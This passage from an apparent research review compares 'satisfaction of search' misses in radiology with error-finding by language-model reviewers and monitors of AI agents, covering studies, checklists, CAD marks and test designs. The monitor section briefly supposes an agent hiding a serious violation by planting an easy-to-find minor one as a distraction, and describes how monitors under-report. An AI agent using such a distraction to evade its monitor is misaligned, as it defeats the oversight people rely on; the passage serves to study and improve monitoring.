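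The strongest systems kept finding errors after the first one or two. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 found 81% of the errors in the machine-learning papers, or more than three per copy. Instructions made a large difference to some models. Claude Opus 4.7 found 37% of the errors in the astrophysics papers when the prompt only asked for a referee report, and 53% when a 471-word prompt named the kinds of error to look for. So with the shorter prompt, it probably missed many errors because it was not checking for those kinds, regardless of what else it had found.

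Skepthical, a system built by Zubeldia and colleagues, has separate modules that pick out claims and check them against calculations or the cited papers. The numerical and citation modules missed errors mainly because they had never selected the claims for checking. This resembles a radiologist missing a lesion because she never looked at that part of the film.

Because the severity of each error was random, Zubeldia and colleagues could test whether blatant errors draw attention away from others. They grouped the planted errors by the severity of the worst other error in the same copy:

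| Worst other error in the copy | Errors found |
|---|---|
| Subtle | 47% |
| Clear | 50% |
| Blatant | 45% |

The differences were not significant. By chance, only about 14 of the 357 errors would have appeared with only subtle ones, so the useful comparison is between clear and blatant companions. Reviewers' detection rate was 4.9 percentage points lower when an error appeared with a blatant one than with a clear one (95% confidence interval, 11.8 points lower to 1.2 points higher). The data are compatible with no effect, but also with a drop as large as the six points that an added nodule caused on chest films.

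This comparison is also a weak test of whether finding one error hides another, because reviewers usually found something in either case. Suppose they find 62% of blatant errors and 45% of the others, roughly the averages for the more capable systems. For any error other than the worst, they would find at least one of the remaining three about 90% of the time when the worst was blatant and 83% of the time when it was only clear. If finding another error reduced recall by 20 points, recall would differ by only about one point between the two groups.

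The experiment also could not test whether the mere presence of other errors affects detection, because every copy had several. Zubeldia and colleagues note that such a test would need copies with one error each, which means 12 copies per paper instead of three. They did not run this test, which they estimate would cost about as much for only five papers as their whole astrophysics experiment.

They also counted how many errors each system found in each astrophysics paper. If finding one error made a system miss others, these counts should vary less than if each find were independent. The actual variation was 1.04 times what independence would produce, which is some evidence against a large effect. But if some papers were harder than others, that would make the counts vary more and could hide the effect.

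### Choosing too few answers

Language models can report too few items even when the task doesn't involve searching a long document. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *SATA-BENCH*, gave 27 models multiple-choice questions with at least two correct options, and sometimes ten or more. Nearly all the models chose too few. Llama 3.1 70B was among the worst, choosing about 1.1 too few per question. People without expert knowledge chose about 0.6 too few.

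The researchers call this count bias. The strongest models had little of it on average. GPT-4.1 chose 0.04 too few options and Grok 3 chose slightly too many. But errors in both directions can cancel out in an average, and no model chose the right number of options more than 48% of the time.

Early stopping is an obvious explanation. If it were the main one, instructing a model to consider every option separately should help. Xu and colleagues tried this with three models, which then chose even fewer options:

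| Instructions | Difference from correct number | Questions with every answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.25 too few | 33% |
| Consider each option separately | 0.64 too few | 31% |
| Told the correct number | 0.08 too few | 54% |

When the models evaluated each option separately, they chose fewer options, and a larger share of their choices was correct. This suggests a stricter criterion, although the models may not have examined every option as carefully as the instructions asked.

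Telling the models how many options were correct helped a great deal, so they often ranked the right options highest but misjudged how many to select. Splitting each question into several, each with one correct option, also helped, raising the share of questions with every answer right to 46%. But splitting also gave the models the number of options to choose, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of removing the other correct answers.

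In a different experiment, Xu and colleagues measured the probability that each of seven smaller models gave to each option as the first token of the answer, and accepted every option above a threshold. These probabilities must add up to 100%, so a higher probability for one correct answer leaves less for the others, as with the image classifier that had to choose between a nodule and a fracture.

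With this method, Qwen2.5-14B found 39% of the correct options. Its recall rose to 61% when it answered a separate yes-or-no question about each option, and to 67% when the researchers removed the most likely option from the list and asked again, repeating this until the model chose "none of the above" or reached a cut-off. The statistical test that removes one outlier before looking for the next works in much the same way. The original loss of recall was a presence effect in the scoring method, and a model that writes out a full list can avoid it by naming the other options later.

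### A stated number of errors

A number in the instructions can determine how many errors a model reports, even if the number is wrong. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, gave six models 123 short passages from essays. According to a human annotator, each passage had between three and seven language errors. Some prompts gave no number, while others claimed that the passage had exactly two errors fewer or two more than it did. The models reported these numbers of errors, relative to the annotator's count:

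| Model | No number given | Told two too few | Told two too many |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +1.2 | −1.7 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.3 | −1.3 | +2.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.2 | −1.6 | +2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 | −1.7 | +1.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −2.1 | −2.6 | −2.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.8 | −3.0 | −2.9 |

GPT-5.4 reported about 12 errors per passage when the prompt gave no error count, and fewer than four when the prompt gave a count that was too low. A model can therefore stop well before it has reported every error it could, for a reason unrelated to what it found first. The GPT and Claude models followed the stated count closely, while the Gemini models hardly responded to it and reported too few errors throughout.

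The students in *Great expectations* also responded to what the instructions implied about the number of targets. They searched for longer when they knew there was something to find, and they found more targets. The models mostly reported more errors without finding more real ones. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o correctly reported one when it wasn't told how many there were. When it was told there were six, it reported the same one and added five that were not real errors.

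Even giving models the correct number of errors did little to help them make the right corrections. In a follow-up with 83 passages, Yang had the models write out corrected versions. Giving the true number raised the score for reporting the right number of errors by an average of 0.22, on a scale from 0 to 1, but raised the score for making the right corrections by only 0.04. A model answering a multiple-choice question can use the number to decide how many options to choose from a short list, whereas a model writing free text can reach the number by making up errors when it recognizes no more real ones.

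The models' counts when given no number are also evidence against a general tendency to stop early. Three of the six models reported at least one more error than the annotator did. Some of the extra reports may have been real errors that the annotator overlooked, and others false alarms, so the higher counts do not show that a model missed nothing.

Instructions for real monitors can also set the number of problems to report, for instance by asking for "the three most serious problems". If the model then doesn't report a fourth problem, changing the instructions is a better remedy than improving the model's ability to detect it.

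### Errors near the end of a file

A model may also miss an error because of its position in a file. Sovrano, Bauer and Bacchelli (2025), in *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization*, collected more than 750 real files, each representing one known security flaw. They moved the flawed lines to different places in files of different lengths. The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, were worse at finding flaws near the end of long files. Dividing the files into smaller pieces raised recall by more than 37% on average.

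Each file had only one planted flaw, so an earlier one could not have caused these misses. But in a file with several flaws, the same weakness could look like a subsequent search miss. Suppose a model finds 90% of flaws in the first half of a file and 60% in the second half, and lists them in the order they appear. If single flaws are spread evenly across the file, it finds 75% of them. When a file has one flaw in each half, the model still finds the later one only 60% of the time. A tester comparing the two rates would see a 15-point drop, even though finding the first flaw had no effect on finding the second.

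The four-version test avoids this mistake by keeping each flaw in the same place whether or not the other is there. Testers who move both flaws around still need to compare versions in which the flaw being measured is in the same place. Sovrano and colleagues contrast their result with earlier studies in which models overlooked information in the middle of a long text, so testers can't assume that models will reliably notice flaws in any particular part of a document.

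Models review longer documents less well even when there are no more errors to find. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on financial documents with about four errors each. A combined score for finding errors and avoiding false alarms fell from 40% to 17% as the documents grew from about 2,500 words to 50,000. A greater number of errors is unlikely to explain the drop, because a separate set of very long documents averaged 3.5 errors each, compared with 4.2 in the main set. But the longest documents were also of different kinds, such as company bylaws, which may be harder to check.

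GPT-4o's results in this study also show why recall alone can be misleading. GPT-4o found 79% of the errors that required only general knowledge to spot, such as impossible dates, while people found 61%. But only 39% of the errors it reported in this category were real, compared with 83% for people. A reviewer that flags so much could become much less sensitive after its first find and still have high recall.

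### Monitors that report the same problem again

A monitor often has to check the same work several times as it changes. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) had models write research proposals under fixed constraints, such as a limit on resources. The models were then prompted over several turns to change the proposals, for example by making them more novel or adding a component. In one version of the experiment, GPT-5.4-mini acted as a monitor and named any broken constraints after each of the first five turns.

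If the monitor had named a constraint, it named it again at the next check 65.3% of the time. If it had not, it named the constraint at the next check 50.2% of the time. Kruthof attributes this difference to selection, not to one report making the next more likely. Some constraints are more likely than others to be reported, perhaps because the proposal keeps breaking them.

Suppose a monitor names half of the constraints 80% of the time and the other half 40% of the time, with each check independent of the last. It will then name about 67% of the constraints it named at the previous check, because most of those belong to the first half, and 50% of the constraints it didn't name. This gap is nearly the same as the one in the experiment, even though no report influences another.

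Kruthof's comparison also concerns the same constraint at two different times. It does not test for a subsequent search miss, in which reporting one problem, such as a broken budget, would make the monitor less likely to report a different one, such as a sample that is too small.

The study gives a clearer reason for caution about monitors that produce lists. A separate GPT-5.4 auditor looked for points where each proposal drifted from its instructions, and it listed exactly three in every one of the more than 500 runs with repeated requests for changes. The number may have come from the auditor's instructions or the required format rather than from the proposals. Either way, a monitor that always lists three problems can find at most 60% of them when there are five, and it must raise two false alarms when there is only one.

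Requiring a verdict on every item avoids such a limit but does not prevent misses. Another language model judged each constraint in turn, and human raters checked 486 of the same items. The raters judged that the proposal had stretched or broken the constraint in 61 cases, while the model reached that verdict in 26. The model could not have stopped early, so it must have overlooked problems or applied a more lenient standard.

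The models in this experiment wrote proposals but did not carry them out. A monitor that watches an AI agent run commands or move files has a different task, because the agent may do something harmful while the monitor is still dealing with an earlier alert. An agent that wanted to hide a serious violation could also make a minor one easy to find, as a distraction. Whether that would work depends on the monitor and on what people do after its first alert.

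### Odd items out

Language models that accept images can take simple versions of the tests psychologists give people. Burden, Prunty and colleagues (2025), in *I Spy With My Model's Eye*, gave three models and 90 people displays in which one item differed from the rest. In the main version, the models had to identify which quarter of the image contained the odd item.

GPT-4o found a noticeably larger circle 83% of the time, and adding more ordinary circles made no significant difference. When the target was only slightly larger, accuracy was 43% and fell as circles were added. A digit in its own color was also easy to find regardless of how many others there were, but a 2 among 5s of the same color became harder to find as 5s were added. People showed a similar pattern with the circles, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Llama 3.2 90B resembled people less closely than GPT-4o did.

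Every display had exactly one target, so these experiments can't show whether finding one target makes a model miss another. GPT-4o did have trouble with some of the same crowded displays as people. In Adamo's study of clutter, nearby letters made a pale T harder for people to find only when they had already found a dark one. An obvious next experiment is to add a second, less conspicuous target to the displays and ask the models for the position of every target.

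The results might not carry over to other models, or even to another version of the same one. Burden and colleagues trained GPT-4o further to find a 2 among 5s or a 5 among 2s. As few as ten examples improved its accuracy modestly, and larger sets also improved its accuracy on displays more crowded than any it had trained on.

### Writing the first finding for the model

None of these experiments compared how often a model reports an error when it is the only one with how often it reports the same error after reporting another, keeping the rest of the document unchanged. So they don't show whether current models make subsequent search misses, as reviewers or as monitors of AI agents. The four-version test could make this comparison, but it would need to be repeated many times because a model may give different answers to the same prompt.

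Researchers can also run an experiment on language models that would be impossible with people. They can write the first finding themselves, as the start of the model's answer, and let the model continue. The document stays the same, so any change in the rest of the answer must come from the words at the start.

Suppose a contract contains a wrong date and a missing signature. The researcher could try four beginnings and measure how often the model goes on to report the signature:

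| Start of the answer | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Nothing | How often the model reports the signature without help |
| A neutral sentence of similar length | The effect of extra text |
| A correct report of the wrong date | The effect of a real first finding |
| A false report of some other error | The effect of a false alarm |

If the model reports the missing signature less often after the correct report than after the neutral sentence, the first finding is probably the cause. If the false report reduces detection just as much, the first error does not have to be real to have this effect. The researcher could also try the same beginnings on a copy that has the signature. If the model then falsely reports a missing signature less often after a first finding, it may have become more cautious.

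She would need to interpret the neutral sentence's results carefully, because that sentence might also lead the model to expect something. A model may also treat words written for it differently from words it wrote itself, and some commercial services do not let users write the start of an answer. If the model reasons before it answers, she would have to put the first finding in the reasoning instead, because otherwise the model might already have noted the missing signature before starting its answer.

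## What helps, and what a machine's mark does to a human reader

Each explanation of subsequent search misses suggests a different remedy. A searcher who stops too soon needs a reason to continue, and one who leaves parts of an image unexamined needs a set order for examining it. If her memory of the first find interferes with her search, she needs a break or a way to hide that find. But if she has become reluctant to report anything else, looking longer may not help, because she may see another anomaly and reject it.

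Whether a remedy reduces the effect is also a separate question from whether it raises accuracy. Suppose radiologists find 60% of faint lesions that are alone and 50% of those beside an obvious one. If a new procedure raises these rates to 70% and 60%, patients benefit, but the gap is still ten percentage points. If the procedure instead lowers the first rate to 50% and leaves the second unchanged, the effect disappears, but patients are worse off.

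### Scanning routes and checklists

According to Adamo and colleagues, Tuddenham proposed in 1962 that radiologists use an automatic scanning device to learn to search films in a fixed order, such as left to right. A fixed order can prevent only misses in which the reader never looks at the lesion. Such misses were common among students searching for Ts but rare in Samuel's study of chest films, so even a perfect search order would have done little for the radiologists in that study.

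A checklist also makes the reader give a verdict on each part of the image. In their 2021 review, Adamo and colleagues contrast checklists that help in other kinds of search with two tried by radiologists, and write of the radiologists' checklists that "they did affect SSM error rates" (SSM means subsequent search miss). The contrast makes sense only if "not" is missing from that sentence, and the original studies mostly support that reading.

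In *Can a Checklist Reduce SOS Errors in Chest Radiography?* (2006), Berbaum, Franken and colleagues had 20 observers read 57 chest films with and without an added nodule. For each film, the observers filled in a checklist page covering the neck, heart, lungs, bones and so on. The nodule did not make them significantly less accurate, but the area under their ROC curve averaged only 0.68, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Observers who had described their search aloud while reading the same films averaged 0.75. Berbaum and colleagues concluded that the advice to use such a checklist was not warranted.

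They later suggested that the booklet had lowered accuracy even on films without a nodule, because readers had to look away from the film and follow a set order instead of their own. The comparison with talking cannot establish this, since talking may have raised accuracy instead. In a later study by the same group, also with 57 chest films, readers without a checklist scored 0.68 on films without a nodule, the same as the checklist users' average. The readers were different, but the match suggests that the booklet may have done little harm.

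The second study removed the booklet. Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues (2016), in *The Influence of a Vocalized Checklist on Detection of Multiple Abnormalities*, had 20 radiologists go through a checklist aloud as they read 64 digital chest images. The group's 2015 study had used the same numbers of radiologists and images but no checklist. In the middle of the readers' range of confidence, the rates were:

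| | Without nodule | With nodule |
|---|---|---|
| No checklist: other abnormalities found | 35% | 29% |
| No checklist: false reports of other abnormalities | 12% | 8% |
| Spoken checklist: other abnormalities found | 46% | 40% |
| Spoken checklist: false reports of other abnormalities | 14% | 10% |

The radiologists with the checklist found more, but the nodule lowered their recall by the same six points. The checklist may therefore have raised overall recall without reducing the effect. The gain is less certain than the drop because it comes from comparing two separate experiments.

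*The Influence of a Vocalized Checklist on Detection of Multiple Abnormalities* breaks its results down by stage, which helps explain why the checklist did not work. With the nodule present, the average number of correct reports fell from 21 to 17, and false reports fell from 17 to 13. Some of the loss came in an opening look at the whole image, where correct reports fell from about 7 to 6. When the checklist prompted readers to examine a particular area, correct reports fell only from about 10 to 9, but false reports fell from 11 to 8. The checklist told readers where to look, but the nodule seems to have made them require more evidence before reporting an abnormality there.

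Accuracy may also have fallen somewhat. With false reports held at 10%, the hit rate in one analysis was 49% without the nodule and 44% with it (p = 0.03). Three other analyses found smaller or less certain drops.

Checklists can still be useful to people who do not yet have a routine. Kok, Abed and Robben (2017), in *Does the Use of a Checklist Help Medical Students*, gave 40 students 18 chest films, and half had a checklist. On films with several abnormalities, the students with the checklist found 50.1% of them, more than the others did. To show that the checklist made students less likely to miss later abnormalities after finding one, the researchers would also need to know how well both groups found the same abnormalities when each was the only one on a film.

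*Development and validation of a checklist* tested a list for checking radiotherapy plans that software had generated. Eight physicists found 27 of 40 planted errors without the list and 35 of 40 with it. They always worked without the list first, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The researchers divided trainees into separate groups. Those without a revised list found 53% of errors and those with it found 70%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

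### Two questions are not always two searches

A reader could also check separately for each kind of target. Nartker, Alaoui-Soce and Wolfe (2020), in *Visual search errors are persistent in a laboratory analog*, tested this and two other remedies in a task modeled on the problem of incidental findings. People memorized three specific pictures and three categories, such as animals or hats, and then searched groups of objects for any of them. They missed about 30% of the category targets, even though no display in the first experiments contained more than one target.

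Occasional reminders, in which a red box marked an item from one of the categories, made no difference. Asking first about the particular pictures and then about the categories didn't help either, and people still missed 35% of category targets. They took a little over two seconds to answer the first question and only about one second more for the second, so most of the searching was over before the second question appeared.

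People searched hardest for a category target after finding one of the particular pictures, which is the opposite of what the satisfaction theory predicts. Perhaps the first answer felt like the end of one task and the start of another.

Only a full checklist helped. When people had to click "yes" or "no" for each of the six targets, they missed about 18% of category targets, but each display took them about 8.5 seconds. Much of that time went to making seven mouse clicks, which would matter less to a radiologist who spends minutes on a scan. But a real list of possible findings would be far longer, and Nartker and colleagues expect that clinicians would refuse to answer a question about each one.

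The checklist experiment also included displays with two of the particular pictures. People missed 1.3% of these pictures when one appeared alone and 4.5% when two appeared together. This comparison counts all the targets regardless of the order in which people found them, so the usual selection bias cannot explain the difference. Asking about each picture by name evidently did not remove the effect. The experiment cannot show whether the checklist reduced the effect, because nobody searched the same displays without it.

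### Thinking aloud

The most promising result with medical images came from an experiment that was not designed to test a remedy. In 2000, Berbaum and colleagues asked readers to describe their search aloud, and the area under the readers' ROC curves did not fall when a film contained a nodule. A smaller effect did appear when the researchers looked only at abnormalities that a reader had found in one version of a film and missed in the other.

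Accuracy was also high, so unlike the printed checklist, talking does not seem to have removed the effect by making readers worse on every film. Berbaum's group had guessed that talkers were following an informal checklist, so they tested formal ones. When those failed, they suggested that talking works better because readers keep searching in their own way. Another possibility is that readers who have to name suspicious features examine them for longer before moving on.

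I consider thinking aloud a promising remedy but not yet an established one, because the evidence that it helps comes largely from comparing readers who thought aloud with different readers in other experiments. A proper test would have the same radiologists read matched films both silently and while thinking aloud, and record how long each reading took.

### Looking again without the first find

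Removing the first find is the remedy most closely tied to a cause, since it should free the memory or attention the find was using. In the 2014 experiments by Cain and colleagues, the loss disappeared when a display came back, after a few other searches, without the T that had been found. The loss did not return even when a colored border marked the display as a repeat. The 22 people in that version found 62.4% of faint Ts that were alone and 62.1% of those they searched for after finding a dark one.

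Each repeat search took an average of 7.3 seconds. The display came back after every click, so someone who found both Ts had to search it three times, the last time to confirm that nothing was left. If a screener finds something in 50 of 1,000 bags, searching each of those bags once more adds about six minutes. The added time would be much greater in a clinic where half the films contain an abnormality.

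The experiments do not show whether second looks produce extra false alarms, because Cain and colleagues excluded trials in which people clicked on wrong letters. They also showed a display again only if the person had clicked on something in it, so a person who had missed everything the first time did not get a second look.

Unlike an airport officer who takes a bottle out of a bag, a radiologist cannot take a tumor out of a film. Software could cover a lesion once she has marked it, but Adamo and colleagues list this among the ideas that still need research. She would also need a break before reading the film again, and even then the patient's history might remind her of what she had found.

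Hospitals sometimes have a second radiologist read the same images. Cain and colleagues see this as another way of splitting up the search, but a second reader who gets the original images will probably also find the obvious lesion first, and may then miss the faint one for the same reason. To test whether a fresh reader avoids the effect, researchers would have to give some second readers the original images and others a copy with the obvious lesion hidden.

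A second reader raises recall. AuntMinnieEurope's *CAD can't outpoint second human reader in chest radiography* describes a Dutch study in which 12 radiologists read 300 chest films. A single reader found 64% of lung nodules on average, and two readers combined found 73.1%. If the two readers' misses had been independent and every nodule either found had counted, they would have found 87%. The shortfall suggests that readers tend to miss the same nodules, or that the method of combining their reports discarded some correct findings.

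### When software finds the first target

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious places on a medical image. A reader who sees a mark on a nodule is in much the same position as if she had just found it herself, but without the effort. If readers miss later targets because searching for the first one exhausts them, a mark should help them find the rest. If they miss later targets because they have the first one in mind, a mark should not help, and it could make things worse by ensuring that they notice the nodule.

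Berbaum, Caldwell and colleagues (2007), in *Does Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Lung Tumors Change Satisfaction of Search*, tested this with marks that were always right. Sixteen readers viewed 57 chest films with and without an added nodule. When the nodule was present, a white dot on a small copy of the film showed its position. Readers had to accept or reject the dot before describing anything else.

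With the marks, readers reported an average of 49 nodules, compared with 43 in an earlier experiment without marks. But the marks did not prevent the drop in detection of other abnormalities when a nodule was present. The area under the curve for these abnormalities was 0.68 without the nodule and 0.65 with it, and this drop did not differ significantly from that in the earlier experiment (p = 0.52).

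So perfect marks on the first target do not remove the effect, but it is harder to tell whether they make it worse. If only reported nodules contribute to the effect, then raising their number from 43 to 49 should enlarge it by about a seventh. For a drop of 0.03, that is a change of less than 0.005, which is far too small to detect with 16 readers.

*Multiple diagnostic task performance in CT examination of the chest* (Schartz, Berbaum and colleagues, 2013) seems to give a more hopeful result. Fifteen radiologists in training read 51 chest scans, 24 of which contained subtle nodules. Simulated CAD marks made the readers much more accurate about the nodules and quicker to find them, without making them less accurate about other abnormalities.

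The difference is that the software marked the conspicuous nodule that led readers to miss other things in the 2007 study, and the subtle nodules that readers were likely to miss in the CT study. A mark helps readers find the item it points to, so software can prevent a subsequent search miss by marking the later target, but marking the first one helps little.

The CT study can't show that marks reduce the effect itself, because other abnormalities did not make readers worse at finding the nodules even without the software. Schartz and colleagues suggest that readers were already finding too few nodules for another abnormality to lower detection much. The readers did substantially better in a later session where no other abnormalities appeared, so a general search may make subtle nodules harder to find whatever else is in the scan.

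### Relying on the software's silence

A reader who uses such software may miss an unmarked lesion because she assumes that an area without marks has no lesions. This over-reliance doesn't depend on having already found a lesion, and it can happen on a film with no marks.

Suppose software marks lung nodules but ignores ribs, and the lesion of interest is a faint rib fracture. Five versions of the reading would separate the possible causes. The hit rates here are invented:

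| What the film contains | Software | Fractures found |
|---|---|---|
| Fracture | Off | 60% |
| Fracture | On, no mark | 54% |
| Fracture and nodule | Off | 52% |
| Fracture and nodule | On, nodule marked | 46% |
| Fracture | On, false mark on normal tissue | 50% |

Turning on the software lowers detection by six points even when it marks nothing, which suggests that readers rely on it too much. The nodule lowers detection by eight points whether the software is off or on, so marking the nodule has not increased its effect. If the fourth figure were 38%, the nodule would lower detection by 16 points with the software on, and the mark would be increasing the nodule's effect. The last row shows what a mark does when there is no second lesion. The researcher could analyze readers who accepted the false mark separately from those who rejected it, though the two groups may differ in other ways.

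As in the four-version test, each version also needs a copy without the fracture, to measure false alarms. The researcher could also tell some readers in advance that the software ignores ribs. That should reduce over-reliance on the software, but it shouldn't reduce any misses caused by finding the nodule.

The 2007 experiment contained two of these five versions, since the software was on for every film and marked only the nodules. If readers relied on the absence of marks, they would have done worse on films without a nodule too, so comparing the two kinds of film would not reveal that reliance. But Berbaum and colleagues noticed that readers demanded more evidence before reporting other abnormalities than readers in the earlier experiments had (p = 0.052). They suggest that the readers may have been searching less. This could reflect over-reliance on the software or differences between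 the groups of readers.

### Newer tools

Studies of newer software mostly measure whether readers find more of what the software looks for, rather than whether they miss other anomalies. Klein, Karmakar and colleagues (2024), in *Greater benefits of deep learning-based computer-aided detection systems for finding small signals*, tracked the eyes of 16 students as they searched simulated breast images for a mass or a tiny calcification. A neural network drew boxes around suspicious places. In three-dimensional images, the boxes raised the area under the curve for the calcification by 0.098, and the students who explored the images least tended to benefit most.

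The boxes seem to have made up for gaps in the students' search. A student who explores little would be just as likely to overlook an unmarked lesion, but the experiment could not test this because no image contained more than one lesion and the students knew which kind they were looking for.

*Using AI to improve radiologist performance in detecting abnormalities on chest radiographs*, a summary from Gleamer, which sells such software, describes a study with 12 readers. With AI, their sensitivity rose by between 5.9% and 26.2%, and their average reading time fell from 81 seconds to 56. Reading time fell by 17% on films with an abnormality and by 38% on films without one.

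Much of that time saving may be harmless, since there was nothing to find on the normal films. But readers who trusted the software to mark every abnormality would also speed up most on unmarked films. To tell efficiency from over-reliance, researchers could add abnormalities that the software does not look for and see whether the faster readings miss more of them.

Readers do not always trust the software enough. In *Validation of deep learning-based computer-aided detection software use*, doctors accepted correct marks for only 67% of the lesions they had missed at first. They accepted 74% of the marks on distinct lesions and 55% of those on faint ones. The software missed 13 of 65 lesions, including half of the faint ones, and at least one human reader found 12 of those 13. A reader who stopped looking after dealing with the marks would miss such lesions.

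False marks are the main drawback. *Evaluating the performance of artificial intelligence software for lung nodule detection* tested a program on 5,722 chest films from ordinary British practice. The program marked 17.5% of them, but only 5.5% of the marked films had a suspicious nodule according to the radiologist's report. That is about 55 correct marks and 950 false ones, though the radiologist could have missed a few nodules that the program caught. If a reader needs ten seconds to dismiss a false mark, dismissing 950 takes more than two and a half hours.

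The program also missed almost half of the nodules in the reports, and its makers had not trained it to find larger masses, which appeared in about a quarter of the reports that mentioned a possible cancer. A radiologist who accepts a false flag on a film with such a mass still has to find the mass without the software's help.

Two simple precautions follow from the possible causes. One is to show the marks only after the reader has finished her own search, so that they can't cut it short. In the Dutch study that AuntMinnieEurope describes, CAD used as a second reader raised nodule detection from 64% to 67.8%, less than a second person did. The other is to tell the reader what the software leaves out. *An evaluation of a checklist in musculoskeletal radiographic image interpretation* describes a checklist that prompts people who read bone images with AI to search the whole image and consider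 things the AI can't assess. Given how checklists have fared with radiologists, this one would need testing on films that contain both marked and unmarked abnormalities.

### Second passes by language models

A language model can review a document again without getting tired, and a tester can control exactly what it sees the second time. But a second pass usually finds more errors even when finding the first error didn't make the model miss others. If a model finds each error 60% of the time and its two passes are independent, it will find 84% of errors across the two, whether the document has one error or ten.

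To test for a subsequent search miss, the tester has to change what remains of the first finding:

| Second pass | First finding still in the conversation | First error still in the document |
|---|---|---|
| "What else is wrong?" in the same conversation | Yes | Yes |
| New conversation, original document | No | Yes |
| New conversation, first error corrected | No | No |

Suppose a model's first pass over a contract reported a wrong date but overlooked a missing signature. If the model notices the missing signature more often in a new conversation than in the old one, something in the old conversation probably made it less likely to notice. The cause could be the date it had reported or its earlier judgment that the rest of the contract was fine.

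In a new conversation with the original contract, the model may find the wrong date first again, as a second radiologist might with the same film. Correcting the date prevents that and most closely matches Cain's displays with the found T removed. If the model does best on the corrected contract, the wrong date was hurting its search, either by being there or because the model kept finding it. The tester should also run the same passes on a contract whose only fault is the signature, to see how much a second attempt helps by itself.

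Asking a separate question about each kind of error addresses several causes of missed errors at once. A model that has to answer "Is a signature missing?" cannot end its list before it reaches signatures or skip that check. In multiple-choice experiments by Xu and colleagues, separate yes-or-no questions raised one model's recall, though partly because the options no longer had to share a total of 100%.

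Each question should go in a separate conversation, because otherwise the model's earlier answers become part of the input for later ones. Asking many questions can also produce more false alarms. If a model wrongly answers "yes" to 5% of questions about errors that don't exist, 25 questions about an error-free document have a 72% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Higher recall would not show that the model had been making subsequent search misses, since a specific question can also help it find an error that is the only one in a document.

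Pooling the reports of several models has similar advantages and drawbacks. Suppose three models each find 60% of the errors in a set of documents. If their misses are independent, together they find 94%. But if none of the three can find a fifth of the errors, and each independently finds 75% of the rest, together they find only 79%. Three models that each make two false reports per document can leave a person with six false reports per document to check. Keeping only the errors that at least two models report would remove many of those, but in the second example it would lower recall to about 68%.

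Pooling the reports of several models can hide a subsequent search miss, but each model remains as prone to it as before. If one model reports the date first and then misses the signature, while another does the reverse, their combined list contains both. Pooling works less well when one error is so blatant that every model reports it first. If reporting that error makes each model less likely to report the signature, adding more models of the same kind will recover some of the loss, but checking a copy of the document with the blatant error corrected may recover it with less computation.
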